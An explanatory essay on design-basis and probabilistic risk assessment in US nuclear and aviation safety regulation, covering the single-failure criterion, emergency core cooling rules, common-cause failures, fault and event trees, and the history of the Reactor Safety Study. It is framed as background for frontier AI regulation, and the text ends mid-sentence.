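# Design-basis and probabilistic safety regulation in nuclear power and aviation, and what they offer frontier AI

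## What safety regulators decide, and the terms they use

Nuclear power plants and airliners can each kill many people in one accident, so governments require a safety authority to approve them before they operate. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Engineers in both fields judge whether a machine is safe enough in two ways. Deterministic analysis means showing that the plant or aircraft survives specified failures, regardless of how likely they are. Probabilistic analysis means estimating how often failures will happen and how much harm they will do. Both agencies use the two methods together, often on the same piece of equipment, and neither treats probabilistic analysis as a replacement for deterministic analysis. People who want to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose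 AI models at a given time, must also decide what is safe enough, and some of them look to these industries for methods.

The decision is hard because the accident that matters most has rarely or never happened. Airlines can learn how tires wear by using them, but nobody can cause hundreds of reactor meltdowns to collect data. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) traces much of the uncertainty in the NRC's major decisions to this shortage of data on rare events. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) quotes the head of the government's reactor safety advisers, who told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment." Design-basis and probabilistic methods are both meant to make that judgment more disciplined.

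### How a reactor can harm people

A reactor makes heat by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium. The fragments, called fission products, are highly radioactive and are the main danger to the public if they escape. They also keep releasing heat as they decay, which control rods cannot stop. According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts still produces 70 megawatts immediately after shutdown. The heat may fall to about 2% of its operating power within an hour and 1% within a day, then decline much more slowly over weeks and months. In a large plant, 1% is still 30 megawatts (Touran 2011).

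A reactor that has been switched off is still dangerous unless something keeps carrying heat away from the fuel. Water usually does this, and most plants need powered pumps to move it. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts. "Core damage" begins before the fuel melts. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* places its start at the point where the damage is enough that a release from the core could affect public health.

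Three barriers separate a reactor's fission products from the public. Metal cladding encloses the fuel. The cooling circuit, a closed system of vessel and pipes that holds the reactor's water, surrounds the clad fuel. The containment, a steel or reinforced concrete structure, encloses the cooling circuit. Engineers call this layering defense in depth, meaning that protection does not depend on any single barrier.

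The barriers are not fully separate. In a pressurized-water reactor, the cooling water passes through thin tubes in a steam generator, and the heat and pressure of an accident can burst one of them. Radioactive coolant then flows into a steam circuit whose relief valves open outside the containment, so fission products can escape even though the containment is intact.

### How an airliner gets its certificate

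A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies to the FAA for a type certificate. The certificate approves the design, so it covers every airplane the company builds to it. The rules for large airliners are in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations.

The applicant does the analysis and the FAA decides whether to accept it. The main analysis is a system safety assessment, which the FAA describes in its rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) as a structured process for identifying the risks in the design of the aircraft's systems and showing that those systems meet the safety requirements. Analysts examine failure conditions, which are the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it, such as loss of wheel braking on landing. The worse the effect, the rarer the applicant has to show it will be. Most of the evidence is analysis on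 paper, with ground, flight or simulator tests where the effects of a failure need confirming. If the design has a novel feature that the existing rules do not cover, the FAA can write special conditions for it. A company that also wants European approval asks the European Union's aviation agency to validate the American certificate, and generally has to satisfy both sets of rules where they differ.

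A reactor license covers one plant at one site, and Siu and colleagues stress that the most important accidents vary from plant to plant with the details of design and operation. A type certificate may cover thousands of nearly identical aircraft. Their operators gain experience quickly, which helps greatly in estimating failure rates, but a mistake in the design is present in every aircraft of that type.

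### Two questions about one pump

Suppose a reactor has a pump that supplies cooling water, and an identical backup pump beside it.

A regulator who works deterministically wants to know whether the plant survives the loss of the main pump. The analyst assumes that the main pump has stopped, for whatever reason, and has to show that the backup alone keeps the fuel cool enough. The physical evidence consists of the backup's measured flow, a calculation of fuel temperature with deliberately pessimistic inputs, and proof that the backup has its own power and that a fire at the main pump would not reach it. A common limit for cladding temperature is 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, about 1,200 Celsius. The answer is yes or no, with some margin, and depends very little on how often such pumps have failed in the past.

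The probabilistic question is how often both pumps will fail together. Here the evidence is mostly records of how often pumps of this kind stop, how often the backup failed to start in tests, and how often it was out of service for maintenance. With invented numbers, if the main pump stops once in ten years on average and the backup fails to start one time in a hundred, the plant loses both pumps 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years on average. Someone still has to decide whether that is rare enough.

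Each analyst needs the other's kind of knowledge. The first can prove that the backup is big enough without learning whether it will start. The second cannot tell which combinations of failures count as an accident until somebody has calculated that one pump is enough. The deterministic question also involves an unstated judgment about probability, since somebody chose to assume the loss of one pump rather than the loss of both during an earthquake. Nourbakhsh, in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, writes that the selection of accidents for deterministic analysis rests on "implied, but un-quantified, elements of probability."

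This is a large part of why regulators combine the methods. The NRC calls its approach risk-informed, meaning that it uses the results of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) alongside its deterministic rules. PRA lists accident sequences and estimates the frequency and consequences of each.

A single FAA regulation combines probability limits with requirements that don't depend on probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that applicants must show every catastrophic failure condition is extremely improbable and, separately, that no single failure can cause one. For the second test, they must assume that any one component fails on any flight, "regardless of its probability." Some equipment has no probability test. For brakes, the rule requires only that a single failure no more than double the stopping distance. The FAA also exempts emergency exit equipment from the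 probability limits, reasoning that evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

### Frequencies per reactor-year and per flight hour

Powers of ten are a compact way to write small numbers. 10⁻³ is one in a thousand, 10⁻⁴ is one in ten thousand, and lowering the exponent by one always divides the number by ten. 5×10⁻² is five in a hundred, or 0.05.

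Nuclear analysts count accidents per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. A hundred reactors running for ten years add up to 1,000 reactor-years. The most common figure, core damage frequency, is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that badly damage the fuel.

A frequency is an average and says nothing about regular intervals. Siu and colleagues take a plant that loses outside electric power with a frequency of 5×10⁻² per year. That does not mean a blackout every twentieth year. It means that the gaps between blackouts average 20 years, and two could come in the same month. At 10⁻⁴ per year the average gap is 10,000 years, which they call a theoretical concept, since no plant will stand that long. Such a number is useful because analysts can combine it with others, and because it gives the probability of an accident over a period that people care about.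 If accidents arrive at random with a steady frequency λ, the probability of at least one in a time T is

1 − e^(−λT)

At a rate of 10⁻⁴ per year, the probability of at least one event over 40 years is 0.4% for one reactor and 33% for a hundred. The single-reactor figure may reassure someone who lives next to one of the plants, but it probably should not reassure the national regulator, who is responsible for all hundred.

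Aviation uses the average probability per flight hour, which the FAA defines as the number of times a failure condition is predicted to occur over the whole life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours they will fly. In practice, analysts divide the chance of the condition on a typical flight by the length of that flight. For faults that only matter at landing, a longer flight therefore lowers the hourly figure without making the landing safer. A chance of 2×10⁻⁹ per flight is 10⁻⁹ per hour on a two-hour flight and 2×10⁻¹⁰ per hour on a ten-hour one.

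Comparing the two industries' numbers directly is risky because they measure different things. The FAA applies its limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and an airliner has many of them. Core damage frequency adds up all the accident sequences in the analysis of one reactor. A year has 8,760 hours, so the FAA limit is roughly 10⁻⁵ per year of continuous flying, but meeting it does not show that an airliner is about as safe as a reactor with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year.

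### Failures that do not happen independently

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 is valid only if the two pumps fail independently. Independence is often a fair assumption for random hardware failures, such as a seal wearing through or a wire corroding. Nobody can predict when a particular seal will fail, but large numbers of seals fail at a fairly steady rate, and counting past failures gives a usable estimate of that rate.

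In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several components that should back each other up. The NRC's examples involve the emergency diesel generators that power a plant's safety equipment when the grid is down. Bad fuel oil can keep two of them from starting. A radiator design prone to plugging could keep one from starting and make the other fail after it starts, which looks like two unrelated breakdowns even though the cause is the same.

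Even a small share of failures with a common cause can make the estimate much too low. Suppose that in one out of 50 stoppages of the main pump, whatever stopped it also disables the backup. That alone causes 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 losses of cooling a year, and the total rises from 0.001 to about 0.003. Replacing the backup with one ten times as reliable only lowers the total to about 0.0021, because the shared cause would still disable it. A backup of a different make, on a different power supply, might help more even if it broke down more often by itself.

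The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, so the loss of two pumps with a shared weakness counts as one failure. A single failure must not be catastrophic.

A design error is a mistake in requirements, design or code, and it is present in every copy of the product. For example, the designer of the backup pump might specify a motor that cannot start when the supply voltage sags. The plant tests the pump 2,000 times at normal voltage, and it starts every time. When the voltage later sags, the pump does not start, and neither would any other pump of that model under the same condition. The cause is the design, not a worn or broken part. The 2,000 tests provided no information about this error because none of them was run at low voltage.

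Under the FAA's definitions, errors may cause failures but are not themselves failures. Because nobody can test every possible state of a complex system, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors before the product flies. This work is more rigorous where the consequences are worse. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics.

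### Chance and ignorance

Even for random failures, an estimate carries two kinds of uncertainty, which Siu and colleagues illustrate with a pump. How many times the pump will fail in its next hundred starts is a matter of chance, and analysts call this uncertainty aleatory. The pump's underlying failure rate has a definite value, but the analyst does not know it exactly. This uncertainty comes from ignorance and is called epistemic.

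More data reduces the uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not the uncertainty that comes from chance. Two failures in 200 test starts give an estimated failure rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 3.6%. Twenty failures in 2,000 starts give the same estimate but narrow the interval to between 0.6% and 1.5%. Even someone who knew the exact rate could not say whether the next start would succeed. Siu and colleagues concede that where to draw the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is partly the modeler's choice. An analyst with a table of failure counts treats the next breakdown as chance, but a mechanic who has just heard the bearing grind may have reason to expect it.

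Those ranges do not account for the worse possibility that the analysis missed an important way the system could fail, which engineers call the problem of completeness. Siu and colleagues write that the thousands of sequences in a PRA reduce this gap but do not close it. Nourbakhsh notes that deterministic calculations are also incomplete, since they do not include every physical process, and that PRA models cannot yet explicitly represent how a plant's organization affects safety. The traditional protection is to build in more than the analysis calls for, through safety margins and defense in depth.

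## The design-basis accident: planning for the worst credible failure

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the NRC took over regulation in 1975. In 1950, its expert advisers on reactor safety feared that the government's reactors at Hanford, Washington, could run out of control and explode. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that they would have dropped their concerns given proof that the chance was one in a million. General Electric (GE), which ran Hanford, tried to estimate accident probabilities but had too little operating experience and computing power.

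Early on, distance protected the public, because an accident at a reactor far from any city could harm few people. Utilities wanted plants closer to their customers, and Walker and Wellock describe how the AEC came to depend more on safety equipment inside the plant and less on remote sites. To decide how strong a containment should be, engineers need to know what accident it must withstand. Reviewers used the "maximum credible accident," the worst one they believed could happen at the plant. If the containment would hold in that accident, they could approve the plant without knowing how often such accidents happen.

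Probability estimates were no more usable in the mid-1960s. Wellock describes two that the AEC obtained while updating WASH-740, its 1957 study of the damage a major accident could do, and that its staff judged useless. One came from a contractor with so little operating data that it could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two a year. The other estimate, based partly on judgment, ranged from 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. Even the top of that range implied only one major accident in 100 million years of running a reactor.

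A bounding case is an accident at least as bad as any that reviewers think credible. To use one, reviewers and applicants have to agree on a physical event, such as a broken pipe, but not on how often it would happen. This approach probably also suited the AEC because the agency was overworked. Between 1965 and 1970, its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%.

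### The General Design Criteria

Regulators replaced the single worst accident with a list of "design-basis accidents." *Reactor Safety* (Apostolakis, 2006) defines these as postulated accidents that a plant must withstand without losing what it needs to protect public health and safety. The list includes breaks in cooling pipes and the sudden ejection of a control rod. For each accident, the applicant must show that the plant stays within fixed limits, using a conservative calculation (one that errs toward a worse result).

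The AEC also wrote down the criteria a plant must meet to pass. Its first draft, in 1965, had about two dozen, and its second, in 1967, had 70. The version it adopted in 1971, the NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, sets minimum requirements for water-cooled plants. Criterion 35, for example, requires an emergency core cooling system that still works when the plant has lost outside electricity and one component has failed.

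Defense in depth applies across the whole set. The NRC's 1999 definition, which Apostolakis quotes, is "successive compensatory measures" to prevent accidents or limit the damage when something goes wrong. A plant should have sound pipes, emergency cooling in case a pipe breaks, and a containment in case the cooling fails. The definition does not specify how many layers are enough or how different they have to be, so two engineers can both believe in defense in depth and still disagree about whether to pay for a stronger containment or a third pump.

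The single-failure criterion is more exact and requires that a safety function still be performed if any one component fails. The 1965 draft applied this only to the systems that shut the reactor down. The 1967 draft extended it to electric power, removal of decay heat, and cooling of the core and containment. The American Nuclear Society's standard *Single failure criteria for light water reactor safety-related fluid systems* (1981) describes how to apply it to both active parts such as pumps and passive ones such as pipes.

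The single-failure criterion is easy to check, and it requires designers to provide backups. But it does not account for how reliable the parts are. Two pumps that each fail on one start in ten satisfy it as well as two that each fail on one start in a thousand. If the failures are independent, the first pair fails together once in a hundred starts and the second pair once in a million. The criterion also does not cover two unrelated failures on the same day, or an operator who switches off working equipment.

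Common-cause failures are harder to account for. Officially, several failures that follow from one event count as a single failure, but the analyst has to think of the event first. Wellock mentions a reactor in West Germany where a manufacturing defect had disabled the relays meant to shut it down. The NRC has since left the single-failure criterion out of Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules.

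### Breaking the largest pipe

The best-known design-basis calculation tests the emergency core cooling system. The limits are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, which engineers call 10 CFR 50.46. An approved way of doing the calculation is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50*. For a pressurized-water reactor, the analysis goes roughly like this:

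1. The reactor has been running without a pause at 102% of its licensed power, the extra 2% being an allowance for instrument error. The analyst picks the distribution of power within the core that gives the worst result.
2. The largest pipe in the cooling circuit comes apart instantly and completely, and water escapes from both ends. The water is under high pressure and far above its normal boiling point, so much of it flashes into steam. Engineers call this stage the blowdown. The chain reaction stops, but stored heat and radioactive decay keep heating the cladding.
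3. The plant loses its outside electricity. The emergency pumps have to wait for diesel generators to start. Tanks of water under gas pressure, called accumulators, need no electricity and empty into the circuit as its pressure falls.
4. The analyst looks for the one component of the emergency cooling equipment whose failure would do the most harm, and assumes that it fails. A diesel generator is a common choice, because every pump that depends on it stops too.
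5. The remaining equipment refills the bottom of the reactor vessel, and the water then rises through the core and cools the fuel.
6. The surviving equipment goes on removing decay heat for as long as the fission products produce it.

The analyst then compares the results with five limits. The hottest point on the cladding may not exceed 2,200°F. Oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The hydrogen produced may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted with steam. The core has to keep a shape that water can still cool, and the cooling has to last. The first three limits concern the reaction between steam and hot zirconium, the main metal in the cladding. This reaction releases heat and hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle enough to shatter when cold water reaches it.

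At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, a 2007 revision of the safety analysis gave a peak temperature of 2,110°F, 90 degrees below the limit. The calculation already uses quite pessimistic assumptions, so the margin is less thin than it looks.

### Where the pessimism enters

Decay heat is the simplest example. Appendix K requires the analyst to assume the reactor has been running forever, take the values for that case from a 1971 industry standard, and multiply them by 1.2. With the extra 2% of power, the total is about 22% above the standard. If the standard gives 60 megawatts at some moment, the emergency cooling has to handle about 73.

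Other assumptions concern the water. During the blowdown, steam rushing toward the break can sweep emergency water out of the vessel before it reaches the core, so the analyst must subtract all the water injected during that period. If the water later rises through the core at less than an inch per second, the analyst must assume that only steam is cooling the fuel. Once a spot on the cladding has dried out during the blowdown, the analyst must treat it as dry until the core refloods, even if the computed conditions would justify rewetting it.

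Since 1988, applicants have been allowed to use a realistic model instead, if they estimate the uncertainty in its results and show "a high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits. This probability concerns the accuracy of the calculation, which still assumes that the pipe breaks.

The siting rules that the AEC adopted in 1962 required a separate calculation for a much worse accident. Applicants had to assume that much of the core melts and that large amounts of fission products escape into the containment, which stays intact and leaks only slightly. They then calculated the radiation dose to people nearby. One application could therefore contain an analysis in which emergency cooling keeps the core from melting and another in which much of the core melts anyway. Together, the analyses show defense in depth, but only on the assumption that the containment holds.

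Pessimistic inputs do not help if a limit is set in the wrong place. The NRC's proposed rule, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), cited research that had found new ways for cladding to become brittle in this kind of accident. According to the NRC (2025), the commissioners sent the final draft back to the staff in April 2024. The old limits were still in force in July 2026.

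### Does surviving the worst case cover the rest?

The central argument for this method, as summarized in the Idaho National Laboratory report *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements* (Weaver, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), is that a plant able to withstand the instant rupture of its largest pipe can withstand any realistic pipe failure. If so, nobody has to list all the lesser failures or estimate how likely they are.

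Planning for the worst failure covers lesser ones only if they are milder versions of the same accident. A nuclear plant well equipped for a large break in a coolant pipe could still be weak against a small one. In a large break the pressure collapses, and pumps that deliver a lot of water at low pressure can flood the core. In a small break the water drains away while the pressure stays too high for those pumps to push water in. The plant then needs different pumps, and the outcome may depend on what the operators do over several hours.

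The rule partly allows for this. Applicants must analyze a range of break sizes, and for each one at least three rates of outflow, because the fastest loss of water does not always produce the hottest fuel. But all of these accidents begin with a broken pipe, and the analyst assumes only one additional equipment failure.

GE made a similar objection in the 1960s. According to Wellock, the company warned that the AEC's list of accidents left out minor mishaps that could grow into a major one. The Reactor Safety Study, the first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents, showed in 1975 that GE was right about this. According to Apostolakis, the study found that small leaks and operating disturbances contributed most of the risk, whereas experts had concentrated on the large break. GE was not a neutral critic, though, since it raised the point while asking the AEC to relax its containment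 requirements.

### The China syndrome

That request arose from a dispute about reactor size. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, while operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. Manufacturers had not enlarged the containments in proportion. In 1966, during reviews of proposed reactors at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, experts recognized that if the core of a reactor this large melted, it might escape containment. It could melt through the steel vessel and then the concrete floor, or set off a steam or chemical explosion that broke the containment open.

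Until then, the containment had been the last defense if everything else failed. Some members of the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted a stronger containment and independent safety systems that worked in different ways. GE proposed enough backups for the emergency cooling that designers could assume it would prevent major core damage. One of its executives mocked the AEC's "almost mystical belief" in containment. Clifford Beck, a technical adviser at the AEC, replied that GE did not see the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective."

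Beck's point is strong, because extra pumps help little against common-cause failures. But the containment was no longer independent in the way he wanted, because its survival now depended on the cooling.

The AEC gave the problem to a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which reported in October 1967. It found a meltdown improbable and the emergency cooling designs reliable, but conceded that if the cooling failed in a loss-of-coolant accident, the containment could be breached. The AEC did not relax its containment requirements in exchange for better cooling, as GE had wanted, but it shifted its emphasis and its research toward cooling. The 1965 draft of the design criteria had required the containment to survive even a complete failure of emergency cooling, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" for such a failure.

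This changed what the large-break analysis could prove. Before 1966, the AEC could argue that even the worst accident would release nothing, but afterward it could argue this only on the condition that the emergency cooling worked. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, later wrote that the nuclear community now had to admit that a severe accident was possible and argue that it was very unlikely. He thought safety had become probabilistic, though the AEC still had no probabilities it trusted.

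### The hearings on emergency cooling

Much depended on the emergency cooling, but it failed when researchers in Idaho tested it in late 1970 and early 1971 on a small model reactor with an electrically heated core. They drained the water from the model and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water went out through the break without reaching the core.

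The model's core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and its layout was quite different. Walker and Wellock do not regard the tests as proof that real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, and the AEC was relying on the same kind of prediction to license full-size plants. The AEC had planned a larger test reactor since the early 1960s, but the project was years behind, partly because the agency had diverted money to a different type of reactor.

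The AEC tried to settle the matter quietly and withheld the results from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria that forced some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless," and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories also had doubts. The agency then agreed to public hearings, which began in early 1972, took 135 days spread over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. Opponents accused the AEC of silencing a staff witness who disagreed with it.

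The result was the rule of January 1974, which is still the core of 10 CFR 50.46. It made what Walker and Wellock call small but important changes to the interim criteria, including lowering the temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. The requirement to subtract water lost during the blowdown addresses what the Idaho researchers had seen. The hearings settled how to calculate emergency cooling performance, but they could not provide the missing full-scale test, and they damaged the AEC's reputation.

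### Whether to keep the largest break

No commercial reactor has had the accident in step 2. Weaver and colleagues count more than 20,000 reactor-years worldwide without one. They estimate that protecting against it costs hundreds of millions of dollars over the life of each unit, and they point out that the rule includes no justification for treating this break as the upper bound. They want the NRC to remove the break from the design basis.

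The operating record alone cannot rule out a rate of one such break per 10,000 reactor-years. Even at a rate of 1.5×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in 20,000 reactor-years would be e⁻³, or about 5%. The case for removal therefore has to rest on knowledge of how the steel behaves. Weaver and colleagues argue that cracks in these pipes grow slowly and leak well before the pipe could break. They also describe a feedwater pipe that burst at the Surry plant in Virginia in 1986, killing four workers, after erosion and corrosion had thinned its wall from 0.5 inches to as little as 0.05. The accident is a reason to keep inspecting pipes, though not a direct counterexample, because the feedwater line was not part of the reactor's own cooling circuit.

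The NRC is moving in the direction they want. Its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2025) would treat breaks at certain locations as beyond-design-basis accidents, which are more severe or less likely than those the safety systems are designed for. The NRC's much broader proposal of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria without a formal exemption. Draft guidance issued with it would reserve the traditional conservative analysis for accidents whose initiating events have a frequency of at least 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year at the upper end of the uncertainty range. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when Hale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the same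 presidential order.

In its letter *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards broadly supports the proposal, which keeps the requirements for defense in depth and safety margins. The committee objects to one assumption in the draft guidance, that a plant which complies with the existing licensing rules automatically has enough defense in depth. It accepts this for large water-cooled reactors, because the rules were written for them, but wants a separate assessment for new designs with different coolants and little operating history.

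## Probabilistic risk assessment: listing accident sequences and estimating their frequency

The large-break calculation deals with one accident chosen in advance. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts start with the whole plant and ask which accidents could happen there, how often, and how much harm each would do. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, credits the definition of risk behind these questions to Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two risk analysts who published it in 1981. By their definition, the risk of a reactor is a list of accident sequences, each with its frequency and the harm it would do.

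An older definition of risk multiplies frequency by consequence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), for example, multiplies the 15 million American car accidents of 1971 by one death per 300 accidents to get a risk of 50,000 deaths a year. The product is a handy summary, but it loses information that the list of accident sequences keeps. An accident that happens every year and kills one person has the same product as one that happens once in 1,000 years and kills 1,000 people, but few people would regard them as equally bad.

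### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts find accident sequences by drawing event trees. An event tree begins with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe or the loss of outside electricity, and runs forward in time. Wherever a safety system should respond, the tree splits into a branch on which the system works and a branch on which it fails. Each complete path is one accident sequence. Six systems would give 64 paths, but analysts can remove many of them. For instance, a path on which the plant has no electricity doesn't need to split at the electric pumps, because they can't work.

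The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path. Each branch probability must account for earlier failures in the sequence, because a pump that almost never fails in tests may be much less reliable in a room full of hot steam.

Most branch probabilities come from fault trees. The analyst starts with the failure of a system and works back to everything that could cause it. If any one of several causes is enough, an "or" gate joins them and the analyst adds their probabilities. If all of them must occur together, an "and" gate joins them and the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided that the causes are independent.

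The Reactor Safety Study illustrates this with the electric power for a plant's safety equipment. The power fails if the plant loses either its alternating current or the direct current that runs the controls. If each loss has a probability of 0.001, the probability of a power failure is about 0.002. (Adding counts the loss of both twice, an error of only one in a million.) The plant loses its alternating current only if the outside grid and the diesel generators both fail, so the tree joins those two failures with an "and" gate. To estimate a failure rate for a system that has never failed, the analyst extends the tree down to parts, such as valves and relays, that have failed often enough elsewhere to leave usable records.

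Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, argue that it is wrong to call this method fundamentally flawed, since it is only applied logic. However, they see a limit in its branches, which allow only two outcomes. A valve may leak instead of being open or closed, and a fire may be small or large, and put out early or late.

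A full assessment of a reactor has three levels:

- Level 1 covers everything up to damage to the core, and its main result is the core damage frequency.
- Level 2 follows the melting fuel and the containment, and estimates how much radioactive material escapes, and when.
- Level 3 adds weather, population and evacuation, and estimates deaths, illnesses and contaminated land.

Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is 10⁻⁴ per year, the containment fails badly in one in ten such accidents, and the wind blows toward the nearest town a fifth of the time. The frequency of a large release is then 10⁻⁵ per year, and the frequency of a large release that reaches the town is 2×10⁻⁶ per year. Errors at each level carry into the next, so the estimates of public harm are the least certain.

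### Two backup pumps and a shared cause

Suppose that a plant loses its normal cooling 0.01 times a year, or once a century on average. Two backup pumps should then start, and either of them is enough to cool the core. Each pump fails once in 100 demands. The event tree has only one path that ends in core damage, the one on which both pumps fail. If they fail independently, its frequency is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year,

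or once in a million years.

Now suppose that 10% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a mechanic who has set both of them up wrongly. Each pump still fails once in 100 demands, so anyone testing a single pump would notice no difference. But that 0.01 now has two parts. The shared cause accounts for 0.001, and failures of one pump alone account for 0.009. The probability that both pumps fail is

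0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081.

Multiplying by 0.01 gives about 0.0000108 per year, or once in 92,500 years. That is about eleven times the first answer, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause.

Adding a third identical pump would reduce the frequency only from 1.08×10⁻⁵ to about 1.00×10⁻⁵ per year if the shared cause disables all three pumps. If all failures were independent, the third pump would cut the frequency by a factor of 100, to once in 100 million years.

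The estimate therefore depends mainly on the 10% share. A share of 1% would give about 2×10⁻⁶ per year, roughly a fifth as much. This share is also the hardest number to obtain. Single pump failures are common enough to count, but double failures are rare, and one plant's records may contain none.

### A death toll without a probability

The AEC's first published estimates of the harm a major accident could cause were in WASH-740, which Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared in 1957 while Congress was considering a law on accident insurance. The study assumed that a reactor lost its coolant and that the emergency cooling and the containment both failed. Wellock gives its worst results as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The AEC's only estimate of the probability came from a poll of experts, which suggested about one in a million per reactor-year. According to Bartel, some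 experts refused to give a number because doing so would have implied that such a number could exist.

Opponents of nuclear power could therefore cite a specific death toll, and the AEC could respond only with a guess at its probability. The update that Congress requested in 1964 raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had grown and contained more fission products. The AEC paid for probability estimates to put this figure in context, but its staff judged them useless, and it did not publish the update.

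In 1953, Bartel writes, the head of statistics at GE's Hanford works proposed estimating the probability of a disaster by treating it as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each link, and combining the results. Eight months later, GE concluded that it could not produce realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the chains, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers knew both statistics and the reactors. GE kept studying how often components and systems fail, but in 1964 its staff admitted that they had not managed to build a failure model.

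In 1962 Bell Labs devised fault trees, a way to organize the chains, for the American ballistic missile program. Event trees came from decision analysis, according to Garrick, who wrote his doctoral thesis on reactor risk in 1968. NASA also took up fault trees in the 1960s but later began to back away from them because the resulting numbers were so uncertain. Critics of nuclear power noticed this change, which began at about the time nuclear engineers were adopting fault trees.

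In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, objected that the choice of design-basis accidents was arbitrary. He proposed considering a whole range of accidents and drew a curve that set the highest acceptable probability for each size of radioactive iodine release. A reactor would be acceptable if its accidents fell below the curve. Farmer thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he made the limits for large releases even stricter.

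In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used records of accidents and disease to compare the risks and benefits of many technologies, hoping to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" By his figures, nuclear power was safer than almost anything else. Wellock notes that later researchers found the public's judgments of risk and its distrust of experts too complicated for this kind of calculation to settle.

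### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC commissioned a new study after Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update. The commission had political reasons to want a reassuring answer, and its general manager hoped the study would bury WASH-740. One commissioner, James Ramey, opposed estimating deaths until the probabilities were convincing. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to direct the work. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" In September 1973, nearly a year before the draft appeared, Rasmussen told Congress he expected the results to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

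The study, also known as WASH-1400, took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. The team analyzed the largest plant of each main type that was about to start operating. Surry Unit 1 in Virginia is a 788-megawatt pressurized-water reactor. Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania is a 1,065-megawatt boiling-water reactor, in which the water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel. Rasmussen's team then applied the results to the 100 plants it expected to be running by about 1980. It argued that this would, if anything, overstate the risk, because safety requirements had become stricter since the design of the two plants began in 1966.

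The team originally planned to use only fault trees. These worked for individual systems but not for the effects of one system's failure on another, so the team added event trees to define the accident sequences.

A few hundred reactor-years of experience were too few to estimate failure rates for most components. The team therefore borrowed records from coal- and oil-fired power plants, chemical works and other industries, reasoning that a valve in a chemical works operates under much the same conditions as one in a reactor. For parts that would have to work amid radiation and hot steam, specialists raised the failure rates and widened the uncertainty ranges. The highest plausible failure rate for a component was typically 10 or 100 times the lowest, and in a few cases 1,000 times. A computer combined these ranges by the Monte Carlo method, picking a random value from each range, calculating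 the result, and repeating this many times to show how widely the results spread.

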